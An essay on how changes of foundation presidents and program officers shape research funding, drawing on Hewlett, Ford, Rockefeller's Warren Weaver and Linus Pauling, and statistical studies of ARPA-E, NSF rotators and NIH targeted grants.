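A president has more power than an officer to replace the strategy. In Devex's *Hewlett Foundation's outgoing chief reflects on social justice legacy*, Kramer described his start at Hewlett as gradual, saying he tried to understand the existing programmes, "not with an agenda", and to see what made sense for them next. Yet over 11 years he led the creation of four initiatives, on democracy, cybersecurity, economic policy and racial justice. Inside Philanthropy's figures for the last three add up to about $56 million a year, or roughly 11 per cent of Hewlett's grants.

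The cybersecurity initiative matters most here because Hewlett was one of few funders in the area. Kramer remembered that "there was no field" of independent experts when the initiative began in 2014. Hewlett gave $15 million each to Stanford, Berkeley and MIT to help build one, and in 2023 it was still among the only foundations giving substantial sums. Whether philanthropy funded this research had depended largely on one president's interest, and the next president could decide whether to continue.

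Kramer tried to make the racial justice work harder to undo. Hewlett's board normally reauthorises each programme every five years, but he persuaded it to commit to this one for ten years, longer than any programme officer's term.

Kramer also helped change what an existing grantee did. ClimateWorks, a climate organisation that Hewlett had incubated in 2008, pooled money from several funders. Devex reports that one of Kramer's first priorities was to have it develop strategies for climate funders instead. This redirection followed a change of president, but some funders disliked the pooled fund and ClimateWorks was already close to collapse, so another president might well have demanded a similar change.

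The MacArthur Foundation went through a much larger change. Julia Stasch became its president in 2014 after years as vice president for major programs. In 2015 she ended several of those programs, including housing, juvenile justice, conservation, and population and reproductive health, to concentrate on a few large efforts. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, an article about how foundations withdraw from grantees, reports that she acted with the board's agreement.

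MacArthur changed its strategy without reducing its spending, and many of its staff stayed. People who had worked on conservation could move to a new climate program, and juvenile justice staff could move to an effort to reform jails. Kramer had described the opposite case, in which a foundation's staff change but its strategy continues. Because MacArthur's strategy changed, a housing grantee would have gained little from keeping the same program officer.

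MacArthur ended its support in four ways, as Stasch explained them:

- It simply stopped grants for early-stage work or specific projects if the grantee could manage without the money.
- Grantees with a longer relationship got closing grants over several years, with the amounts worked out in consultation.
- Where a whole initiative was ending, MacArthur could spend three or four years securing its results and introducing grantees to other funders, sometimes at a higher cost than before.
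- Certain grantees received a last, time-limited investment, such as the one to establish midwifery in Mexico's health system.

Grant totals can therefore mislead for years after such a decision, since spending on a field may rise while the foundation is leaving it.

Heather Gerken, previously dean of Yale Law School, became president of the Ford Foundation in November 2025. In October 2026 she announced a strategy centred on the foundations of democracy, with seven programmes on subjects including the rule of law, trustworthy information and inclusive economies. It is Ford's largest change of strategy since her predecessor, Darren Walker, made inequality the priority in 2015, according to Pollard (2026), in *The Ford Foundation, one of the world's largest grantmakers*. Ford will close some existing programmes but has declined to say which of its more than 2,300 grantees will lose their funding.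 From January 2027 its staff will work in three temporary units that maintain existing grants while preparing new ones.

Ford expects to give about $700 million in 2027, so most of the grants that would show the strategy's effect are still to come. Gerken calls the strategy "an evolution, not a revolution" (Lake, 2026, *The $18 billion Ford Foundation is getting its biggest overhaul since 2015*). That is partly fair, because by some counts Ford was already the leading American funder of democracy work. *Heather Gerken is Flipping the Script at the Ford Foundation*, an essay based on a long conversation with her, also concludes that she is continuing some shifts that Walker began and adding others.

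Both presidents have sought to give grantees more general operating support. Walker, explaining the earlier overhaul for the Ford Foundation, reported that most of the feedback concerned how Ford gave money, not what it funded. Grantees wanted fewer project grants and more general operating support. In November 2026 Ford set a worldwide minimum of 50 per cent for multiyear support of this kind. Grantees' complaints may well explain this policy, but they hardly explain why Walker chose inequality or Gerken chose democracy. If Ford keeps to the minimum, its new priorities should affect research mainly through its choice of grantees.

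### When the new direction comes first

Shmavonian's interviews support the possibility that a foundation sometimes changes direction before it hires a new program officer. Foundations that focused on local communities, for instance, looked for people who had run community organisations, so a foundation that changed its strategy would probably hire a different kind of person.

The Gill Foundation, which funds work on gay and transgender civil rights, seems to have followed this order. Rodger McFarlane became its executive director in 2004 and began by leading a planning process. Staff and consultants interviewed more than 50 leading figures, and the foundation reorganised itself into five centres. But in McFarlane's account in *Beyond the Rhetoric*, the founder, Tim Gill, had already concluded, after 26 states banned gay marriage within four years, that giving generously to good groups was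 not enough. The bans and Gill's change of mind had created the demand for the strategy that McFarlane designed.

Turnover can also result from a decision by people who stay. In 2020 Peter and Jennifer Buffett, the donors behind the NoVo Foundation, wound down much of its support for women and girls, turned towards local community projects and halved the staff. Anyone comparing staff lists with grants would find heavy turnover alongside a new portfolio, although the same two donors were in charge throughout.

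Ford's case is less clear. Walker announced his departure in 2024, and nothing suggests that the trustees removed him to change course. They then chose Gerken, a specialist in constitutional law and democracy. In the Ford Foundation's (2025) announcement, more than a year before the new strategy, she said she looked forward to working with the board to "protect democracy and the rule of law". The trustees also help to design programme strategy, although they leave the approval of about 1,400 grants a year to the president and senior staff, according to the Ford Foundation's *Board of Trustees* page. They must have known roughly what direction she would take. However, the chair praised Gerken's experience, leadership and values in general terms, which does not prove that the board had settled on a new direction.

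Foundation funding for democracy tripled between 2016 and 2020, according to figures from the research service Candid that Pollard cites, so another Ford president might also have given the subject more money. Gerken's influence is easier to see in a smaller decision she made in 2026, when she doubled Ford's immigration budget using presidential funds that another president could have spent on something else.

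## What archives show: Warren Weaver at the Rockefeller Foundation

Gerken's decisions will take years to show in the work of Ford's grantees. Historians can trace an older staff change from the job offer to its effects on laboratory research, because the Rockefeller Foundation in New York kept its officers' letters, diaries and internal reports. In January 1932 the foundation elected Warren Weaver, a mathematics professor at the University of Wisconsin, to direct its natural sciences division. Weaver focused the division on a single purpose, applying the methods of physics and chemistry to living things. The programme ran from 1933 to 1951, and in 1938 he coined the term "molecular biology" for the field it supported.

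Few scientists could easily have replaced Rockefeller's money. The division had roughly $2 million a year. Rees (1987) calls this a large percentage of the research funds available in the United States in 1932 in *Warren Weaver*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences. In *The Management of Science*, the historian Robert Kohler (1976) notes that government and industry spent more, but on research they designed and carried out themselves. University scientists depended on the large private foundations.

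### What the foundation funded before

Until 1928 several Rockefeller boards gave money to science, but almost none of it was for particular research. One of them, the International Education Board, granted $16 million to the natural sciences between 1923 and 1929, and only 1.6 per cent of that went directly to research. Most of the boards' money for science paid for buildings and endowments, and universities decided what to study. The trustees preferred this because choosing projects might look like "dictating the course of scientific research". By the mid-1920s, however, universities had grown so much that the foundation could no longer influence all of academic science this way. Kohler argues that it could stay influential only by concentrating on fewer subjects.

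Raymond Fosdick, John D. Rockefeller's chief counsel, merged the boards in 1928 into one foundation with five divisions. He committed the foundation to supporting research in universities and gave each division's officers considerable freedom to choose which research to support. Officers therefore had this freedom more than three years before Weaver arrived.

From 1929 to 1932 the natural sciences division spent $11.9 million, two thirds of it on capital gifts and only $368,000, about 3 per cent, on individual research grants. Marine biology and oceanography received 26.5 per cent of the money and the rest of biology 10.5 per cent. Weaver replaced gifts to institutions with grants for a particular kind of research. A count of dollars by subject would miss much of what he changed, because more than a third of the money was already going to biology and oceanography.

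### Who wanted the change

Max Mason, the president who hired Weaver, was a mathematical physicist who had taught him at Wisconsin and written a textbook with him. Mason had first given the job to Herman Spoehr, a plant physiologist, in September 1930. Spoehr wanted to develop the basic sciences behind agriculture and especially forestry, but he resigned within a year. Mason then looked for a successor in the physical sciences. Arthur Lamb, an organic chemist, showed some interest but would not give up research.

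When Weaver visited New York in the autumn of 1931, the trustees asked for his ideas. He predicted that the most striking progress in science would soon come in biology, and urged them to support biology with the methods and machines of the physical sciences. Rees reports that he also said he was the wrong person to run such a programme because he had no training in biology, but he still went home with the offer.

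Rees presents this as Weaver persuading the trustees, but Kohler writes that both the trustees and Mason wanted to hear it. At Wisconsin, Mason and Weaver had often discussed a new kind of biology. Mason had also made grants for X-ray crystallography, which uses the way a crystal scatters X-rays to work out how its atoms are arranged, and he thought it might eventually be useful in biology.

If Spoehr had stayed, the division would probably have spent much of the 1930s on plants and forests. Kohler concludes that the choice of field was historically contingent, and that one person could have an unusually large influence between 1929 and 1932. But Mason chose Weaver knowing his views, so Mason deserves part of the credit usually given to Weaver.

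Mason also made the programme narrower than Weaver had wanted. Weaver's first detailed plan, from autumn 1932, included psychology, the structure of matter, probability theory and the sciences of the earth and atmosphere. Mason cut everything except earth science and "vital processes", which covered the physics and chemistry of life, including genetics. The trustees ended the earth science grants in 1934. The Depression had reduced the yield on the foundation's securities from 6.59 per cent of their book value in 1929 to 4.21 per cent in 1933, and there was little money for side interests.

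In 1934 the trustees also had Fosdick review all the foundation's work. One of the outside experts, Simon Flexner, directed the Rockefeller Institute, where scientists chose their own problems. He objected that a planned programme would lead researchers to take up subjects in order to get grants, and he feared that officers "captivated by their own notions" had imposed their ideas on laboratories. He thought he could have named projects that scientists had framed to fit the foundation's scheme. Fosdick conceded the general point, writing that if a foundation announced an interest in astronomy, plenty of institutions would "develop a zeal" for it.

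Fosdick still kept the programme. To save money, the trustees abolished the research grants that universities could spend as they liked and cut fellowships outside the favoured fields. These cuts gave the officers control of a larger share of the remaining money.

### How quickly the money moved

The 1933 statement of the new programme changed how the foundation chose what to fund. Previously it had looked mainly for leading scientists and institutions, whatever they worked on. Now the foundation would choose a field first, and officers would look for leading people within it. Mason ruled that no project would qualify just because it was interesting, so in principle the change applied to nearly all of the division's new grants.

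Spending changed more slowly. By the end of 1934 Weaver had selected 39 projects. At the usual $6,700 or so each, they would have cost about $260,000 a year, or 13 per cent of the $2 million available when he arrived. Meanwhile, the cost of winding up the foundation's older programmes was peaking. As at Hewlett, comparing total spending soon after the handover would have understated the new officer's influence.

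Weaver later estimated that the foundation spent roughly $90 million on experimental biology between 1932 and 1959. That averages $3.3 million a year, more than the division's entire budget in 1932, so most of the money must have come in later years.

### Finding and persuading scientists

Weaver needed scientists who would use physical methods on biological problems. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, which holds the foundation's records, he and his staff looked for researchers whose work crossed disciplines and persuaded them to take up biology. They started with contacts from the earlier Rockefeller boards, and two officers in Paris, Wilbur Tisdale and Harry Miller, covered Europe.

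Weaver's main tool was the project grant, which usually lasted three years and often paid for physical scientists and biologists to work together. Harold Urey and a group of biologists and biochemists at Columbia University received one to use heavy water in biological experiments, and the physicist Niels Bohr and two colleagues in Copenhagen received one to study physiology with radioactive isotopes. In Sweden, The Svedberg adapted the ultracentrifuge, a machine that spins samples fast enough to separate large molecules, for biochemistry. Because each grant funded a specific piece of work, Weaver could choose the work carefully and, in Kohler's words, often "discreetly" influence it.

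Much of the change came from whom Weaver chose to fund. Most of his biochemistry grants went to chemists, physicists, physiologists and others from outside the discipline, who he thought were doing its most promising work. The older leaders of American biochemistry were conspicuously absent from the grants. They could carry on as before and still lose ground to newcomers with better equipment.

Weaver distinguished between paying for more research and changing it. In an internal report of 1936, he admitted that a considerable part of the money had added to the quantity of research "without changing, in any significant way" its nature or quality. But he believed that certain projects and changes of interest would not have happened without the money. He cited nine scientists, including Bohr and the chemists Linus Pauling and Thorfin Hogness, as the best evidence. Weaver had an interest in claiming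 an effect, so his admission is more credible than his list.

Hogness's publications fit the claim. Hogness studied reactions in iodine and cyanogen gas before Weaver's grant to the University of Chicago in 1934. By the end of the decade he was publishing on haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and on the proteins that cells use in respiration.

Scientists also had their own reasons to move towards biology. Chemists had promoted it throughout the 1920s as a field full of opportunities, and the geneticist T. H. Morgan and his school expected the next major advance to be a chemical understanding of the gene. During the Depression many people blamed physical science for unemployment, and some physical scientists turned to biology partly to restore their prestige. Kohler does not count how many made the move without Rockefeller money, a figure that would show how far scientists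 and the foundation were responding to the same circumstances.

### Linus Pauling

Pauling's letters show how the foundation's money affected one grantee. He made his name at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) by working out the structures of minerals. The encyclopedia entry *Pauling, Linus Carl* records a first paper on molybdenite in 1923, a dozen more publications on crystals in the next three years, and rules in 1928 that allowed him to solve the structures of mica, talc and topaz. Mason had funded him before Weaver arrived. From 1932, Pauling received $10,000 a year from the foundation for three years, and he spent it mainly on methods for finding the structure of fairly simple molecules.

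As that grant neared its end, Weaver wrote to Pauling on 23 November 1934 that further support would probably be $10,000 for one year, for problems of biological significance. Three days later Pauling (1934) applied for funds to study haemoglobin. He asked for three years because the problem was too hard to solve in one, and wrote that he was "anxious to begin" a direct attack on biological problems. Caltech would add $5,000 a year for related fundamental research. On 27 December Weaver wrote that the foundation had agreed to all three years. He reminded Pauling of the foundation's interest in biology and medicine, and was pleased that Caltech's contribution would let him "direct a larger proportion of our aid" to biologically important substances.

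Pauling dated his application 22 November, before Weaver's letter reached him, so Weaver did not tell him to study haemoglobin. But Pauling already knew what the foundation wanted, and had recently met one of Weaver's colleagues. The letters do not record what Pauling and the colleague said to each other.

Pauling's enthusiasm is also hard to judge, since he was writing to the man who would recommend his grant. In January 1935, when he had secured three years of funding, he told Weaver that the more biochemistry he read, the more enthusiastic he became. That is better evidence of his interest, though he would eventually need another renewal. The announcement of an Oregon State University archive, *New website details Linus Pauling's breakthroughs in protein structure* (2013), attributes his change of subject to a lack of funding during the Depression and adds that Rockefeller paid for most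 of the new work.

The evidence suggests that the money changed what Pauling studied but not how he studied it. He kept his X-ray and quantum-mechanical methods, applied them to blood instead of minerals, and planned to continue his earlier fundamental research on a smaller scale with Caltech's money. This is redirection, even though he might truthfully have reported little pressure if the Center for Effective Philanthropy had surveyed him in 1935. A survey records how a condition felt to the grantee, while the letters also show what the condition was, when Weaver stated it and how much money depended on it.

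Ten years later, in a letter of 18 August 1944, Pauling proposed that the foundation pay for a large post-war project on the structure of proteins, with perhaps twenty additional full-time assistants. Weaver replied on 21 September that the foundation was interested, but he questioned the scale of the plan and doubted that Pauling could find so many trained people. In 1945 Pauling and the geneticist George Beadle asked for $6 million over 15 years to pursue the central problems of biology. *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (García Deister, 2011) describes protein research as central to the foundation's programme at that time. By this stage at least some of the influence ran from Pauling to Weaver, who had first drawn him into biology.

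### Whether the programme created molecular biology

Historians disagree about how Weaver's programme affected molecular biology. Kohler credits Weaver with changing the direction of several disciplines, above all biochemistry. In the late 1930s, a new generation of biochemists appeared who could use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge, and the programme supported many of them. In a later book, Kohler argued that Weaver cared less about solving particular problems than about helping people who worked across disciplines.

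In *The Molecular Vision of Life*, Lily Kay (1993) attributes the growth of molecular biology to systematic efforts by leading scientists and their sponsors, especially at Caltech and the Rockefeller Foundation, to direct biology towards a shared vision of science and society. Her account begins with the foundation's earlier interest in "social control" through the human sciences.

Some of Weaver's words support Kay. In a report to the trustees in February 1934, he asked whether genetics could advance so far that people might "hope to breed, in the future, superior men". But Weaver was then defending an insecure programme, and some trustees wanted the money spent on immediate problems such as crime. A month later Fosdick warned him against presenting the programme too zealously. Weaver may have believed what he wrote, but the report is better evidence of what he thought would persuade trustees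 than of why he wanted the programme.

Pnina Abir-Am challenged the foundation's importance in a 1982 article in *Social Studies of Science*. In García Deister's account of her argument, Weaver's policy was to transfer techniques from physics to biology by funding carefully chosen scientists who were also good administrators. Abir-Am called this the "colonisation" of biology by physics. She accepted that the foundation was one of the steadiest sources of money between 1930 and 1960, but argued that its contribution to creating the discipline that emerged in the 1960s was more apparent than real.

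The journal published four replies in 1984, by John Fuerst, Ditta Bartels, Robert Olby and Edward Yoxen. Fuerst argued that physics had supplied techniques and also defined which problems molecular biologists would study. Yoxen doubted that the transfer of techniques was central. He saw the programme as an attempt to select problems, experimental systems and methods, and so to change what counted as an explanation in biology. Olby discussed Weaver's support for Pauling and for William Astbury, who studied large biological molecules with X-rays. Abir-Am answered that Fuerst and Yoxen had mistaken the foundation's philosophy for the policy it carried out.

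García Deister takes Abir-Am's side and extends the argument to the operon, the first mechanism to be worked out for how cells switch genes on and off. François Jacob and Jacques Monod, of the Pasteur Institute in Paris, described it in 1961. Gene regulation was not on Pauling's list in 1945, though it should have been if the foundation had identified the great problems of biology and paid people to solve them. Jacob and Monod did not start with it either. Jacob was studying viruses that lie dormant in bacteria, while Monod, on another floor, studied how bacteria adjust their enzymes to the available food. They later came to see that both sets of results showed the same phenomenon. The foundation helped the institute mainly by supplying equipment.

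This is good evidence that Weaver did not plan the discoveries of the 1960s. It is much weaker evidence that he had little effect on what scientists studied in the 1930s, and a supplier of equipment can still influence which experiments are possible. Abir-Am accepted that the foundation sped up the move to molecular methods. She disagrees with Kohler and Kay mostly about the later discipline, and by then governments had become the main funders.

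*Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* (Rheinberger, 2012) allows for both views. It credits Weaver with a vital role in preparing the ground for molecular biology before the war. The field then grew through local groups in places such as Cambridge, Paris and Caltech, and many of its main findings in the 1950s and early 1960s came from small international collaborations that no single funder directed.

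### The trouble with a famous success

Weaver's defenders often cite the Nobel Prizes his grantees won. Beadle, himself a grantee, identified 18 laureates between 1954 and 1965 who had worked on some aspect of molecular biology. Fifteen had received Rockefeller money, on average more than 19 years before the prize. Another grantee, the physicist Max Delbrück, told Weaver in 1967 that he could hardly have made his contributions to biology without the foundation's support.

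The early dates show that Weaver was not simply rewarding famous people. But the figures do not include the grantees who achieved little, or equally promising scientists who received no grant. If the foundation supported most of the able young people in the field, most of the winners would have been its grantees even if the money had made no difference. Delbrück's testimony is more direct, but he gave it to his benefactor thirty years after the first grant.

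Weaver is also a biased example, since people remember him because molecular biology flourished. The Rockefeller Foundation presents him as a model of success in its advice on building networks, and the online post *A Report on Scientific Branch-Creation* credits him with basically creating the field. Edwin Embree, another Rockefeller officer, started a programme in "human biology" in the mid-1920s that included brain research and racial biology. It did not survive Fosdick's reorganisation, and hardly anyone cites it as a lesson in philanthropy. Weaver's programme had failures too. It paid for research on a faint radiation that dividing cells supposedly gave off, an idea scientists had abandoned by the end of the 1930s.

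Weaver's case shows that a new officer can change a dominant funder's grants and some grantees' questions, but not how often this happens. Conditions were also unusually favorable, since the post had been vacant, the president shared Weaver's ideas, and Weaver stayed for 27 years.

### From molecular biology to agriculture

Weaver also planned the foundation's move from molecular biology to agriculture, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. By the 1950s government and industry were funding molecular biology on a larger scale. Weaver argued that the new biology could improve plant breeding and so help to end hunger. The agricultural work stayed within his own division.

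A researcher who looked only for changes of programme officer would find no cause for this shift, because Weaver held the post before and after it. The presidency changed hands between Mason's retirement in 1936 and Dean Rusk's arrival in 1952, so new leadership may have contributed. But Rusk cannot have started the move, because he took office after the experimental biology programme had ended. In his report for 1958, he still described the sciences of living things as the main emphasis of the foundation's science programme. That heading is broad enough to include crops, so it would not have shown the second major change of Weaver's career.

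## What statistical studies of research funders show

Weaver's letters cover one officer and a few dozen grantees. Public research agencies hold records on thousands of proposals, which economists have used to measure two things relevant to turnover: how much an individual officer changes which projects get money, and how readily scientists change subject when a funder offers to pay for it.

The effect of a new officer depends on how much officers differ in the projects they choose and how readily scientists change subject for money. If all officers chose much the same projects, replacing one would change little. If officers choose differently but scientists rarely change subject, a new officer would mostly pay different people for work they already do. A new officer could redirect many existing grantees only if officers differ and scientists will change subject for money.

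### Program directors and their reviewers

ARPA-E, the US government's agency for high-risk energy research, gives its program directors unusual freedom. Each director designs a program around a technical target, such as a cheaper battery for electric cars, invites proposals and recommends which to fund. According to the National Academies, the law lets directors use their own judgment in recommending projects rather than binding them to reviewers' scores. The head of the agency nearly always accepts their recommendations. Directors serve renewable three-year terms.

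ARPA-E still asks outside experts to score every full proposal. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, could therefore compare the projects the agency funded with those it would have funded by ranking proposals on score alone. They collected 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, with an average of three reviews each. For example, in a battery programme that funded 9 of 74 proposals, they counted any funded project outside the nine highest average scores as one that the director had chosen despite the reviewers.

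Of 165 completed projects, which had received $393 million, 55 per cent were choices of this kind. The figure is 52 per cent if proposals are ranked by their lowest score instead of their average, and 47 per cent if they are ranked by their highest. If directors had ignored the reviewers' judgments of quality, it would have been about 69 per cent, the share of proposals that the agency rejected. Directors therefore agreed with reviewers only slightly more often than chance would produce.

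Among proposals with the same average score, directors preferred those on which reviewers disagreed. One enthusiastic reviewer helped a proposal, while one hostile reviewer did it little harm. The projects that directors chose despite low average scores were about as likely as the other projects they chose to lead to a publication, a patent application or a commercial step such as private investment. These are early results, and Kearney has a financial interest as an investor with a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.

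The main weakness for studying turnover is that Goldstein and Kearney compared directors with reviewers and not with each other. Two directors who each funded five battery projects against the reviewers' scores might have picked the same five. An agency that always hires people who like risk could replace all its directors and still fund a similar list. Each director made too few decisions for Goldstein and Kearney to measure individual preferences. In interviews, some directors said they wanted a mix of safe and risky projects, and others preferred risky ones throughout. Some of the 55 per cent probably depends on who holds the post, but the data do not show how much.

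The figure also leaves out the choice of subject, which may be a director's most important decision. It covers only choices among proposals that answered an existing call. A successor more interested in power grids than in batteries would receive different proposals.

Staff do not always use the freedom they have. From 1990 to 2006 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the largest US funder of non-medical research, let its staff make small, short grants without the usual peer review. Staff used this option far less often than the agency had expected, according to the Good Science Project. Goldstein and Kearney suggest that ARPA-E's directors are bolder partly because they cannot make a career there, and so have no reason to build a record of safe choices.

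### Temporary staff at the National Science Foundation

About a third of the NSF's scientific staff are "rotators", academics on loan from their universities, who stay two years on average. They do the same job as the permanent program directors, which includes choosing reviewers, leading panels and recommending grants. Their superiors rarely overrule them. A former rotator recalled that "it was not a democratic vote" and that they made the final recommendation after the panel had met.

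Lampraki, Kolympiris and colleagues (2023), in *The new needs friends*, tested whether rotators fund different work. For each grant, they calculated what share of the same programme's grants from the previous two years, about 150 on average, had abstracts with almost nothing in common with the new grant's abstract. Their main comparison was between 19,380 grants handled by 457 rotators and 3,113 grants handled by 41 permanent directors in programmes that had never hosted a rotator.

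When a rotator had handled a new grant, the share of earlier grants dissimilar to it was 25 percentage points higher, after adjustment for the year, grant size and several other factors. For a new grant compared with 150 earlier ones, that is about 38 more dissimilar grants. When the comparison was with recent articles in leading journals instead, the gap was 10 points.

This is some of the best evidence that new people move a programme away from what it used to fund, although it does not show what they move it towards. The NSF does not release rejected proposals, so the study cannot rule out that rotators received more unusual ones. Staff told the researchers that they divided proposals by expertise and otherwise more or less arbitrarily, which makes that explanation less likely. The permanent directors also worked in different programmes, and statistical adjustment may not remove every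 difference between subjects.

Rotators are also active researchers, so a new permanent director might not have the same effect. The rotators who had published with the most co-authors chose the most novel grants, and several described using their contacts to find sympathetic reviewers. This fits Shmavonian's suspicion that an officer's acquaintances affect the grants.

A second comparison in the same study more closely resembles a change of staff. Lampraki and colleagues compared grants handled by permanent directors in years when their programme had a rotator and in years when it had none. A rotator's presence raised the share of dissimilar earlier grants by only 1.8 percentage points, or about 3 in 150. The effect was larger, at 6.4 points, in the comparison with journal articles. Both effects disappeared when the researchers assigned rotators false arrival dates, as they should if the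 rotators caused them. Permanent directors apparently adjust to a rotator, but very little when measured against their programme's earlier grants.

Rotators can also affect grants after they leave the NSF. *Learning by Seconding* (Kolympiris, Hoenen and Klein) studied university scientists who had received no NSF money in the five years before a colleague's secondment. It compared them with similar scientists in similar departments that had no rotator. In the strictest comparison, of 431 scientists, the rotators' colleagues each raised about $138,000 more from the NSF in the five years after the rotator came home. *The value of insiders as mentors* (Hoenen and Kolympiris) found that newly appointed assistant professors also benefited, within two years of a rotator's return.

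The extra money hardly changed what the colleagues studied, since the keywords of their articles before and after overlapped almost perfectly. In interviews, rotators said they had pointed colleagues towards suitable programmes and helped them present their work in ways that appealed to reviewers. A funder's grants may therefore shift towards people who know a departed officer without anyone's research changing. An application that uses the funder's new vocabulary is also only weak evidence that the applicant's research has changed.

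The sample is small for such a large effect. Of 203 rotators whose dates and length of service fit the study, Kolympiris and colleagues found usable records for the departments of only 37. They also lacked the rejected applications, so they relied largely on interviews to conclude that the rotators' colleagues had written better proposals rather than more of them.

### The price of a change of subject

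The National Institutes of Health (NIH) let scientists propose their own subjects in open competitions. They also issue requests for applications, which set money aside for a topic the agency has chosen. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used 453 of these requests from 2006 to 2009 to estimate how much money it takes to make a scientist change direction. Myers compared scientists whose earlier work was close to a request's topic with scientists whose work was further away, and requests that offered more money with requests that offered less.

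To measure distance, Myers used an algorithm that compares the topics in two documents, here the request's objectives and the scientist's previous publications. Each topic gets a weight in each document. The algorithm multiplies the two weights for every topic and adds up the results:

similarity(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b), where w(j, x) = λ(j, x) × √(1 / f(j))

The sum runs over all topics j. λ(j, x) is larger when topic j appears more often in document x, and f(j) is how common the topic is in the whole literature. Multiplying the two square roots gives 1/f(j), so rare topics count for more. A shared topic that appears in 1 per cent of the literature adds 20 times as much to two documents' similarity as one that appears in 20 per cent, other things being equal. Two papers on the Zika virus are therefore much closer than two papers that only mention cells.

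The unit of distance is one standard deviation in the similarity between NIH applicants' new proposals and their earlier work. Myers illustrates it with a scientist whose last paper reported a trial of a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. An average next project would be something like a study of a DNA vaccine against an immunodeficiency virus, also in rhesus monkeys. A project one standard deviation closer would be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine. An outsider would hardly notice the difference, but a funder would have to offer four times as much expected funding for the more distant project to make a typical scientist indifferent between the two.

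An earlier version of the abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces, puts the fourfold increase at an extra $1 million a year. That implies a starting point of about $333,000. A foundation that supports ten such scientists and wants work one step away would face roughly these costs:

| What the foundation does | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Leaves the ten scientists on their present subjects | $3.3 million |
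| Pays the same ten to move one step | $13.3 million |
| Replaces them with ten who already do the new work | $3.3 million |

The extra $10 million in the second row would pay for 30 more scientists who already work on the new subject, if they exist. A new officer with a fixed budget would therefore normally do better to change grantees than to change what grantees study. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the published paper, also concludes that closeness to a scientist's earlier work matters much more than money. Being in the top percentile of similarity to a request affected a scientist's decision to apply roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile did.

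Myers's estimate may be too high for other subjects. NIH staff said they use requests to fill gaps in their portfolio, and scientists may have left those gaps because the work was unattractive. Biomedical researchers also face high costs when they change subject, because a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. A researcher who works mainly with computers might change subject for less money. Political pressure, however, may have lowered the estimate, since Congress tends to ask for research on diseases where scientists also see opportunities.

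The study also covers only applications, not what scientists later did in the laboratory. The figure of four times is an estimate for a typical scientist. Some were already thinking of moving and would have needed little persuasion, so a funder that needs only a few people can start with them. Myers also found that targeted grants may be worth their extra cost, because more productive scientists tend to pursue them.

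### Deaths, fixed terms and other sudden departures

Officers often leave for reasons related to the direction of their grants, which makes it hard to tell what their departure caused. Deaths rarely have such a connection, so their effects are easier to identify. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with the fields of similar scientists who lived.

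After a scientist died, their former collaborators published less in the field. Researchers who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6 per cent more on average, and they drew on different earlier work. Myers interprets this to mean that scientists from neighbouring fields move in when they face less competition or fewer gatekeepers. The study tracks published articles, so it does not count anyone who tried to enter the field and failed.

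The finding about eminent scientists' deaths suggests that losing one powerful person can change a field even if nobody chooses a new direction for it. The comparison with program officers is imperfect, because a scientist's death does not transfer a budget to a successor with other ideas. The finding also shows that following only established researchers can be misleading, since tracking the collaborators alone would have made the field appear to be in decline.

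No study, including those published in 2025 and 2026, appears to have tracked how a funder's grants and grantees change when one program officer replaces another. The nearest equivalent is research on academic journals by Brogaard and others (2014), as described by Kolympiris and colleagues. While professors served temporarily as journal editors, their university colleagues published much more in those journals, and the papers were of high quality.

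Funders with fixed staff terms would be good subjects for such a study because they set departure dates years in advance. Hewlett's single eight-year term is better than ARPA-E's renewable three-year term, since a decision not to renew may reflect a change of direction. A researcher would have to use each Hewlett officer's scheduled departure date, not the actual one, because officers who leave early may do so for reasons connected with the grants.

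The NSF, which lost nearly 500 of its roughly 1,800 staff in 2025, may provide another opportunity for study. In April, Harvey and Hiar (2025) reported in *‘Handcuffed’: NSF travel freeze threatens to drive out talent* that a travel ban might also drive out rotators. The staff losses had little to do with the research in any one field, which would make their effects easier to study. But the government was also cutting staff at its other science agencies, so it would be hard to separate the effects of losing particular program directors from those of everything else that happened to American science that year.

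### Why a dominant funder could have more influence

All the estimates for funders come from public agencies that use outside reviewers, in fields where scientists can also apply to other funders. So they probably understate the effect a new officer can have at a foundation that pays for most of a field.

Outside review limits the officer's influence. Even at ARPA-E, directors saw several experts' scores before they decided. Open Philanthropy's approval process, as Toner described it, had no outside panel, so a successor there had fewer independent opinions to contend with.

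Access to other funding matters even more for Myers's estimate. A scientist who ignored an NIH request could still enter the agency's open competitions, so the request had to beat a good alternative. The finding that it took four times the money to attract scientists therefore applies to people who had other options, and is little evidence of what they would do to keep a grant they already depend on.

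A hypothetical laboratory spends $1 million a year, of which $700,000 comes from one foundation. A new officer says the foundation will not renew the grant for the present subject but would pay the same amount for another. If nobody else will replace the $700,000, the laboratory must change subject or shrink drastically. The foundation has redirected the laboratory without spending more. Weaver similarly offered Pauling the same yearly sum for a new subject.

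A dominant funder can also raise a scientist's chance of getting a grant. Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of getting it, so a scientist with a one-in-five chance of a $333,000 grant has expected funding of about $67,000. Raising the chance to four in five quadruples that figure. A public agency cannot offer such odds in a competition with many applicants, but a foundation officer who invites a proposal and supports it internally may come close.

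Individual preferences are also less likely to cancel out in a field where two or three people recommend most of the grants, because there may be nobody with different tastes to balance a new officer's. Goldstein and Kearney's data covered 33 programmes, so one director's enthusiasm for a particular technology would barely affect the agency's total.

But a dominant funder does not have this power over every grantee. A researcher who dislikes the new priorities may find a job at a university or a company. An AI safety organisation that gets less than half its money from any one source could refuse an officer's offer, much as Myers's scientists could ignore an NIH request, though Redwood could not refuse so easily.

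## Who decided Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants, 2015 to 2026

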